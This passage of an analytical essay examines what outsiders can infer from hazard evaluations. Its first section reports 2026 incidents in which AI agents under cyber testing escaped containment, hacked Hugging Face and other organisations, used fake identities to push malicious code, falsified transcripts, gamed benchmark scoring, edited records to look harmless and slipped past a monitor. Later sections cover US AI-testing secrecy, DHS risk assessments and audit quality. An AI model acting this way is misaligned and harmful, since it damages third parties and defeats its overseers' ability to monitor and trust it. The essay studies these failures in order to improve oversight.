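The incidents all occurred during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In these tests, an agent typically has to break into a practice target, often to retrieve hidden data. Testers usually turn off the safeguards that stop the public from using the model to hack.

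OpenAI's technical report dates its incident to 8–13 July. Agents reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed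 those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a test on seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

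| Incident | When it happened | When the tester noticed | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 19 July | Suspicious activity on OpenAI's internal systems |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | Assembling transcripts for METR |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | A general security alert |

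### What outsiders could have believed

Before July, outsiders had some warning about the models but very little about the tests. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a restricted environment when told to try, and had then posted about it online without being instructed to, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). A careful reader could have predicted from this that capable agents would sometimes overstep their instructions.

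No reader could have learned that some of Anthropic's supposedly offline tests were online, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, had noticed the misconfiguration. If a model report had stated that these tests ran without internet access, the statement would have been honest but false, and it would still have earned credit on a reporting checklist. The theory of unravelling assumes that sellers know what they are selling, so it does not cover faults that the evaluator has not found.

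Anthropic's disclosure of an escape in April may have given false comfort by suggesting that the company notices escapes when they happen. The earliest of the three incidents it reported in July also dates from April, and it went unnoticed for about three months. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. When METR later counted that model's uneventful weeks of public use in its favour, a version of it had already broken into a third party's systems during a test. METR's statement about public use was accurate but did not cover testing.

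AISI had published guidelines on isolating agents under test, which outsiders could reasonably have taken as a sign of expertise. But it kept giving agents open internet access in cyber tests, a practice it had judged acceptable for weaker models. AISI admits it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

Outsiders also had to revise what they first learned from the disclosures. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real. By September, researchers had rerun that model from the same point many times, and it stopped in only about one run in twenty. They also found that stronger hints that the setting was real hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour until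 the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to investigate. They published a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

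OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. They could not query the model that did most of the damage. Their records were incomplete, and in about 7% of the transcripts agents had falsified some entries, apparently as small experiments.

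The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. The investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

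They had planned to stay two days. By the end of those two days they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After two more visits they had about 1,300, which they estimate cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. They substantially revised their report after each of these visits. If they had stopped after two days, the public would have received a less accurate report from the same trusted people.

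OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, write in a footnote that they were aware they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents there runs for an initial eight weeks.

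### What an incident is evidence of

The 2026 incidents differ in whether they cast doubt on a test's containment, the tester's internal checks, or the test's validity as a measurement.

At OpenAI, agents broke through containment. In the tests Anthropic ran with Irregular, containment failed because someone had left a path open. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, so they did not escape, but it made the mistake of allowing more access than the test needed.

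The evidence about internal checks is worse for the two companies than for AISI. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline, added protections and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. At Anthropic, individual runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and nobody noticed the attacks until the company went looking for them. AISI caught its incident within days and stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, although it had no monitoring designed for the test itself.

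The Hugging Face case casts doubt on the test's scores as well as its security. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets in ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running, cannot be exploited in the way the task requires. Such tasks make a model look less capable than it is, as wrong official answers do in Humanity's Last Exam. The agents had also worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's scoring would have accepted those answers, which would make a model look more capable than it is. Without knowing how often each error occurred, an outsider can't tell whether the published score was too high or too low.

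The incidents also showed a gap in the tests of whether models behave well. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no permitted solution. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The method could therefore find the behaviour, but the earlier tests had not covered the right scenario.

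The lower figures for the newer models are harder to interpret. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training has improved the models or the models recognise the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Evaluation awareness may also make behaviour worse, because models often justified attacks by reasoning that everything around them was simulated, as it is in a replica. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions the simulation.

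### Why disclosed incidents are a biased sample

The incidents happened between January and July, but all three organisations made their first disclosures between 21 July and 4 August. The disclosures came close together because of when people searched for incidents. Two of the organisations that Claude had broken into hadn't noticed until Anthropic contacted them, so without the search the public would probably never have heard of those cases.

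A developer that searches harder for incidents therefore reports more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer with sound testing has a 20% chance of an incident each year and an 80% chance of finding and disclosing it if it happens. A developer with unsound testing has a 60% chance of an incident and a 20% chance of finding and disclosing it. The sound developer then discloses an incident in 16% of years and the unsound one in 12%, so a disclosure is slight evidence of sound testing, with a likelihood ratio of 1.3. If both were equally likely to find and disclose their incidents, the ratio would be one third, and a disclosure would clearly count against the developer.

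An outsider who wants to compare developers needs to know how each one searched. Anthropic reported the number of transcripts it searched, the two stages of the search and the set it had missed. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is more informative than no report, but it is hard to weigh without the number of runs. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The two disclosures also do not show that other developers had no incidents to report.

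### What a clean record can show

Statisticians have a simple way to interpret a record with no events, called the rule of three. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing none is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No events in 300 trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 1%.

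AISI's test shows that a clean record over a few runs is weak evidence that a model is safe. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models never overstepped in the remaining 44 runs, which puts an upper bound of about 7% on their rate as a group. But each model had only about nine runs on average, and the upper bound for nine clean runs is 28%. Because that is higher than Mythos 5's 21%, the test can't show that any one of the five was safer than Mythos 5.

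Detecting rare events takes far more trials. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester with 1,000 runs would see no bad runs 96% of the time. To bound the risk at one in a million, a tester would need about three million runs without a bad one.

The rule gives no meaningful bound for Anthropic's 481 million transcripts. It would put the rate of further serious incidents below about one in 160 million, but most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they were hardly trials at all. The rest were not independent, since many came from the same few set-ups. All four incidents occurred in tests built by one partner, and four of the runs attacked the same company. The number of different set-ups is a better guide to n than the number of runs. Old runs are also weak evidence about newer and more capable models.

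The rule also assumes the tester sees every event. If a search catches only a share d of them, the bound becomes 3/(nd), which grows without limit as d approaches zero. Anthropic's wide search recovered all four known incidents, but that result is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. Incidents staff already know about are also probably easier to find.

Concealment lowers d most for the most important events. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to hide its actions. But in AISI's case, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public.

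### From cyber tests to biological ones

The hacking incidents should lower confidence in the same organisation's biological testing only if whatever caused the fault in its hacking tests, such as a flawed benchmark, also affects its biological tests.

Most biological tests don't share the containment problem. A virology exam or an uplift trial does not need an agent that can attack other computers, and the people who build these tests usually have different skills from those who build cyber tests. AISI says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. Anthropic's wide search included many non-cyber tests and found nothing comparable. Biological tests in which an agent runs software for many hours are closer to the cyber tests, and the models' tendencies may carry over to them. In simulated coding tasks unrelated to security, Mythos 5 tried to escape its restricted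 environment in about 60% of runs.

Cyber and biology evaluations are more likely to share internal checks, because the same managers decide how much time staff spend reading transcripts and how quickly a model must ship. An organisation that doesn't read cyber transcripts closely enough to notice an attack on a real company may also overlook a biology transcript in which the model scored zero only because it refused a question or misread its format.

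Faulty tasks are another possible link. ExploitGym had impossible targets, and AISI found that a misconfigured prompt had led agents in some runs to conclude that no permitted solution existed. An organisation that doesn't check whether its cyber tasks are solvable may not check its biology tasks either.

Suppose an outsider puts the chance of a serious fault in a developer's biological testing at 15%, or 50% if the cause of the cyber fault affects the whole organisation. If the cyber fault was an open network path, the chance of an organisation-wide cause might be 10%, which raises the estimate only to 18.5%. If the fault was that nobody read the transcripts, that chance might be 60%, which raises the estimate to 36%. These numbers are invented. A developer could replace some of the guesswork by saying whether it has reread its biological transcripts since July and how many unsolvable tasks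 it found.

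## Government hazard assessments the public cannot read

The public knows a good deal about the July incidents because all three organisations, including the British government's institute, published accounts of what went wrong. But government testers often publish only a decision, or nothing. Outsiders then have to rely on the expertise of the people who did the work and the official standing of the body that employs them.

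In 2026 the United States government adopted rules for testing American AI models but would not publish the rules, so outsiders have little besides public signals from which to judge those tests. Two older American assessments, one of bioterrorism and one of an animal-disease laboratory, show how far the same signals could be trusted, because outside experts later read the work.

### How American testing went quiet

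The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small testing unit within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave the leading role to other agencies. It directs them to build classified benchmarks for models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. NIST has only a consulting role, and by its own terms the order does not authorise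 mandatory licensing.

About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that report and adds that CAISI would likely keep testing models internally.

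NIST's publication list shows that since June CAISI has released a draft guide to uplift studies, which is open for comment until February 2027, and reports on three Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) therefore went too far when it said by November that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". However, the list shows no assessment of an American model since June.

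It is hard to say how much the June instruction changed, because CAISI seems to have published little about individual American models before then. The assessments on the list go back to 2025 and name five models, all Chinese. The list does include a joint pre-release test with the British institute, from when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. An outsider who saw only the list might not have noticed that anything had stopped.

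Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took details of CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft off its website without explanation. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

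### A finished framework and 132 pages

The White House finished its voluntary testing framework around the beginning of August. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks to the news site Axios, which Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) summarises. The framework reportedly covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out a 30-day review of each covered model. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with logged access, and even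 the developer's employees would face restrictions on using it.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four government bodies for the framework's text, participants and legal basis. It sued on 1 September, and the White House science office released 132 pages within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out and learned little except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

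The two sides then reached an agreement in September. But in early November, Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

An outsider can infer less from these redactions than from the ones Anthropic made in its reports, because METR had read Anthropic's hidden passages and could say whether they mattered. Nobody independent of the government and the participating companies has done the same for the 132 pages, so a reader can't tell whether the grey boxes cover a careful testing plan or routine scheduling emails.

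The government has also affected who else may test a model before its release. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing a Politico story, reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from Britain's AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, explaining that "they're American companies."

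A test by a second government is one of the few ways to replicate a secret evaluation, since AISI can handle sensitive material and has its own staff and methods. If AISI sees a model only after the American review, it can still find a mistake, but perhaps too late to affect the release. The two governments still work together on Chinese models, and in July they published a joint assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

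### What outsiders can still see

| Signal | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who works at the testing bodies | The government can attract capable people, but has removed or moved several | Who designs and runs the classified tests |
| CAISI's earlier reports | It can test Chinese models and explain its results | How it would treat a stronger American model |
| Models that the government held back and restored | Officials will act on a concern | Whether the concern was justified and what resolved it |
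| What developers say | OpenAI wanted CAISI to be stronger | What the tests contained or found |

The staffing evidence is mixed because several agencies share the work. The NSA has a large cybersecurity staff. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, another of the three agencies responsible for the classified benchmarks, has lost a third of its employees and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. An outsider who hears that "government experts" tested a model does not know which of these agencies supplied them. Burns's removal suggests that CAISI's leaders keep their jobs only as long as the White House approves of them, but it is weak evidence about the competence of the people who stayed.

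CAISI's published work is the best sign of competence. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared the Chinese company's models with American ones on performance, cost and security. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI later put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. The ranking used nine widely used public benchmarks, so other researchers could repeat much of the work. But *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that TRAINS, the multi-agency group that CAISI oversees for testing upcoming models, had not disclosed which benchmarks it would use.

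Both DeepSeek findings also suited the government, which wants American models to lead. They may well be correct, but they can't show whether CAISI would publish a result that embarrassed an American company or the White House. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that CAISI was refusing to publish findings on content manipulation by Chinese AI, so even its record on Chinese models may be incomplete.

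The most visible government action of the year is weak evidence about the framework, because it came before the White House finished the testing process in August. On 12 June, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a reporter explained that officials feared users could get around Fable 5's safeguards with the right prompts, though few specifics were public. The eighteen-day suspension is consistent with the government finding a serious flaw that Anthropic then fixed, but the government may also have overreacted and backed down.

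Developers may not be free to say more than they do, because the executive order provides for nondisclosure terms without saying whom they bind. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in the week before the June report, which suggests that it respected the centre's work, or at least preferred CAISI to the likely alternatives. That support deserves some discount because CAISI examines OpenAI's own models.

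### The arguments over secrecy

The government has the usual good reasons for hiding the benchmark questions. Hiding even the threshold is defensible, because a developer could otherwise adjust a model to score just below it and avoid the review.

These reasons don't apply to the framework. Protect Democracy notes that the executive order classifies only the benchmarking. The White House has acknowledged that the framework is unclassified, but an unnamed official told Axios "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia may read it, according to The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The government has shown the document to several companies, so it hardly counts as an evaluator that is unable to disclose it.

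The White House's silence about its framework is weaker evidence of bad testing than a developer's silence would be. Unravelling, the logic by which outsiders assume that whatever is withheld is poor, works when those with good results gain by disclosing them. Grossman's seller of apples speaks up because a good box fetches a higher price, but the White House has nothing to sell and may gain little from showing that its tests are good. It may also want to keep its freedom to change the rules, or may be used to secrecy. The silence is stronger evidence that officials don't want others to hold them to the text.

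Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that secret terms invite corruption as well as mistakes that openness could prevent. Her organisation is suing the government, so it has reason to put the case strongly, but the demand for openness comes from both parties. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of left and right that wants the framework published, and notes that most open-source developers were not shown it. The office of Senator Budd, a Republican, released a letter urging the White House to let CAISI publish again because its research helps American companies build and test models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

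*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) raises the objection that bears most directly on test quality. The NSA director helps set the standard for a covered model and also decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch an error. This objection would hold even if everyone involved were competent and honest.

### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

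The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had a similar arrangement for bioterrorism. A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of biological threats, and the department's biodefence centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland produced the first large assessment in 2006. It compared the risks from 28 disease agents and toxins. The public could not read it, but DHS asked the National Research Council, which ran studies for the National Academies, to review its method.

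The analysts had used an event tree, a diagram that divides an attack into steps. Experts supplied probabilities for each step, such as the chance that terrorists would choose one agent over another or release it indoors. The analysts multiplied the probabilities along a path to get the chance of that particular attack, then multiplied the result by the expected harm to get the attack's share of the risk.

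Engineers developed this technique for machines, but terrorists, unlike machines, may well change their plans in response to a new defense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack with agent A would kill 1,000 people, an attack with agent B would kill 900, and experts think terrorists are equally likely to choose either. The expected toll of an attack is 950. A vaccine then cuts the toll from agent A to 100. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll falls to 500, and the vaccine seems to save 450 lives. But terrorists who always pick the deadlier agent will switch from A to B, so the toll falls only from 1,000 to 900, and the event tree has overstated the benefit by a factor of 4.5.

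In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (National Research Council, 2008), the committee's central criticism was that DHS had not treated terrorists as intelligent adversaries who watch American defences and respond. The committee also found the documentation incomplete and very hard to follow, and parts of the modelling more complex than the data could support. DHS had presented the risk of each biological agent relative to the others, which hid whether the total was large or small. The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected these faults.

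DHS continued the programme and produced further assessments. One of its officials, Steven Bennett, wrote a partial defence with Ezell and colleagues, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), which argued that no single method was likely to be enough in such a new field. The argument was reasonable, because a model of an intelligent adversary also relies on guesses about what the adversary wants. Specialists could reasonably disagree about event trees, but it is much harder to defend documentation that a committee of specialists could not follow.

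### The animal-disease laboratory in Kansas

The second case produced figures that anyone could compare. DHS planned to build the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF) in Manhattan, Kansas, in cattle country, to study foot-and-mouth disease and other dangerous animal infections. Congress held back construction money until DHS had assessed the risks of the site and the National Research Council had reviewed the assessment. DHS and its contractors did the assessment twice, and two committees reviewed it.

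| DHS assessment | Chance that foot-and-mouth virus escapes and causes infection, over 50 years | Equivalent yearly chance | Committee's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Nearly 70% | About 1 in 42 | Important gaps, and the real risk could be higher |
| 2012 | 0.11% | About 1 in 45,000 | Improved, but technically inadequate in critical respects |

The 2010 assessment put the economic cost of an outbreak at $9 billion to $50 billion. DHS responded that its first estimate left out safety measures it planned to add, and that the second reflected a much more developed design. Better engineering can reduce risk, but the estimated yearly chance of an outbreak had fallen about a thousandfold in two years.

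The second committee did not believe the new figure. In its 2012 evaluation of the updated assessment, it wrote that DHS had assumed unrealistically low rates of human error, underestimated how much infectious material could get out, and dealt poorly with the possibility that one cause could defeat several safeguards together.

A risk estimate can depend heavily on whether safety barriers fail independently. Suppose a virus must get past three barriers, each of which fails once in 100 occasions. If the failures are independent, all three barriers fail together once in a million occasions. But if one in ten failures at the first barrier has a cause that also disables the other two, such as a power cut or a badly trained shift, all three fail together about once in 1,000 occasions. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence can therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of a thousand, even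 with complete knowledge of the virus.

DHS went ahead, and the building formally opened in 2023. It will be a long time before the laboratory's safety record shows which estimate was closer. Even if the 70% figure were right, the laboratory would have a 79% chance of operating for ten years without such an outbreak, so a decade without one would favour the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

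### What credentials predict

DHS issued the 70% estimate in 2010 and the 0.11% estimate in 2012, with the same official standing both times. An outsider who trusted the department because of that standing would have had no way to choose between them. Outsiders could tell from it who was responsible for an estimate, which is useful when something goes wrong, but they could learn almost nothing about the estimate's accuracy.

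Expertise is more informative, though less than people tend to assume. Trained people are less likely to confuse two viruses or write a hacking task that makes no sense. A good published record also helps, because it shows what a particular team has done and lets others look for mistakes. But nearly every government body that assesses serious hazards employs qualified people. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of sound assessments and 85% of unsound ones have well-qualified staff. Seeing such staff should then raise an outsider's confidence that an assessment is sound only from 50% to about 53%. Researchers have measured the effect of expertise among financial auditors.

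The experts' fields also matter. The committees' main complaints about DHS concerned how adversaries make decisions, how often people make errors, and how failures combine, which are subjects for decision analysts and safety engineers more than microbiologists. The American framework for AI could suffer from a similar mismatch. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but testing an AI model well also requires skill in elicitation. CAISI has more experience testing models, but it belongs to an agency that the order only asks others to consult.

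The same reasoning limits what outsiders can infer about one hazard from a trusted assessment of another. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework's tests as cybersecurity assessments. If the government clears a model under the framework, outsiders learn nothing about the model's biological weapons risk, however good the testers are.

Even a government team with the best people in the field could not measure uplift properly in a review of up to 30 days. That is enough time for automated tests and some expert red-teaming, but participants in the Active Site laboratory trial needed eight weeks just to do the experiments.

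Independence is the hardest thing to infer from a staff list. Under the mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the same centre must test commercial systems for dangers, guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure American dominance of international standards. Its staff may keep these jobs separate, but finding that a leading American model is dangerous would make the last two harder. The officials who now oversee the centre also work for a president who has promised to promote the industry.

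### Three reviews, three failures

All three DHS assessments described here had serious faults, but three cases are too few to show that expert government assessments are usually bad. Even if they were a random sample, three failures out of three would be compatible with a true failure rate as low as 37%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Two of the three also concern the same building.

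They were not a random sample, either. Congress insisted on the Kansas reviews because the project was controversial. Suppose that 30% of all such assessments are seriously flawed, and that 60% of the flawed ones but only 20% of the sound ones attract an outside review. The flawed share of reviewed assessments is then

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 56%

which is nearly twice the true rate. The selection can also run the other way. DHS asked for the bioterrorism review itself, and an agency that volunteers for scrutiny may be more confident in its work than one that avoids it. In that case the assessments nobody has reviewed could be worse. Reviewers also look for faults, and a committee that DHS had asked for improvements to its method was always going to suggest some.

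The cases are good evidence for the narrower conclusion that qualified people working for a responsible department can produce a seriously flawed assessment, and that outsiders may have no sign of it until someone independent reads the work. They also show that independent review doesn't require publishing anything dangerous. The committees explained in a public report what was wrong with the bioterrorism method, without telling terrorists how to carry out an attack.

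The Federation of American Scientists proposes something similar for AI. Government-funded research centres that already have secure facilities, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the classified benchmarks. They take no money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a model passes. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them, so those centres would be judging their own sponsor's work. DHS also paid for the National Academies' reviews, which still twice concluded that it could not rely on its own numbers. However, the committees, not DHS, decided what their public reports would conclude, and the proposal would need to give the research centres the same right.

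## Financial audits: public measures of quality checked against confidential inspections

Outside experts reviewed only three of the government assessments described above, too few to show how often such assessments are sound. In company auditing, inspectors have re-examined thousands of confidential audit files. Researchers have matched the inspectors' findings to public measures of quality for the same audits, so they can calculate how well the public measures predict what inspectors find.

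### Auditors and their inspectors

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish yearly accounts and pay an independent accounting firm to audit them. The auditor checks samples of transactions, confirms balances and examines the company's internal controls. It then gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to matter to investors.

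Investors see an auditor's opinion but not the working papers behind it. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* (2023) calls audit quality "inherently unobservable", and waiting to see whether the accounts prove accurate doesn't help much in judging it. If 3% of companies drafted accounts with a material error, an auditor who signed everything unread would still be right 97% of the time.

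After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect auditors, who had until then reviewed one another. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors, all former auditors, usually pick audits that look risky and spend about a week on each, reading the working papers and questioning the audit team. If they conclude that the team did too little work to support its opinion, they record a deficiency. The public report describes the deficiency but leaves out the client's name, so investors can't tell whose audit it was.

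### Fifteen measures and two sets of inspections

Most accounting researchers can't see working papers either, so they use measures they can compute from public data. Aobdia (2019), in *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?*, checked fifteen of these measures against two confidential datasets, one from PCAOB inspections and one from accounting firms' internal inspections of their own completed audits.

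Of the fifteen measures, only three were significantly associated with deficiencies in both datasets. These were the audit fee, whether the company restated its accounts (corrected them after publication), and whether it reported a profit just above zero, which can be a sign that managers inflated the figures to avoid showing a loss. Seven measures were associated with deficiencies in only one dataset, and five in neither.

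Aobdia reasonably concludes that academics and practitioners share common ground in identifying poor audits, but in a sample of thousands even a weak measure can be statistically significant. An earlier working paper by Aobdia, *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, shows how weak these measures are. It uses only the PCAOB data and covers 3,997 inspected audits from 2003 to 2012, of which 27% were deficient. The table gives the frequency of three public signs among deficient audits and among the rest. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a sign appears in deficient audits than in the others, and the last column applies it to the 27% starting rate.

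| Public sign | Deficient audits | Other inspected audits | Likelihood ratio | Chance of deficiency if present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts restated | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 36% |
| Profit just above zero | 17% | 13% | 1.3 | 33% |
| Warning that the company may fail | 9% | 5% | 1.8 | 40% |

A restatement is among the most serious public signs of a poor audit, but it raises the chance of a deficiency only from 27% to 36%. The absence of a restatement lowers the chance to 26%, as does the absence of either of the other two signs. Most companies show none of the three, so outsiders usually learn almost nothing from them about whether an audit was deficient.

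Combining the measures helps little. Given one deficient audit and one other inspected audit, chosen at random, someone using the best public measures together would pick out the deficient one 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Facts about the client and its auditor, such as the client's size, give 58.6% on their own, and adding the measures raises this to 61.3%. The working paper puts the measures' combined explanatory power at between 6% and 15%.

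Accruals, the part of a company's profit not yet received as cash, were slightly informative about deficiencies when they were unusually large in either direction. A more elaborate measure of how well accruals match cash flows did not predict deficiencies, and neither did a small increase in profit over the previous year.

Going-concern opinions, shown in the table's last row, were associated with worse audits in the PCAOB data. An auditor issues one when there is substantial doubt that a client will survive the coming year. Researchers had treated these opinions as a sign of a good audit, because clients dislike them and often change auditors afterwards, so issuing one takes independence. The working paper suggests that the opinion acts as a disclaimer that makes an auditor less likely to lose a lawsuit, so the team may do less work. Failing companies may also keep poor records that are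 hard to audit, although the result held when the analysis allowed for financial distress. Cautious language in a model report could have a similar effect, since a developer that has already warned of uncertainty has less to lose from a thin test.

The weakness of the public measures is partly due to how inspectors work. They look at only some areas of each audit and record a simple pass or fail, so an audit that barely passed counts the same as an excellent one. They also deliberately choose risky audits. The working paper corrected for this selection by using two categories of company that the PCAOB inspected less often for reasons unrelated to risk, and its results held. But it could not name the categories or publish that stage of the analysis without revealing how the PCAOB selects audits, so readers have to take that part of the method on trust.

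### Accusations as a second yardstick

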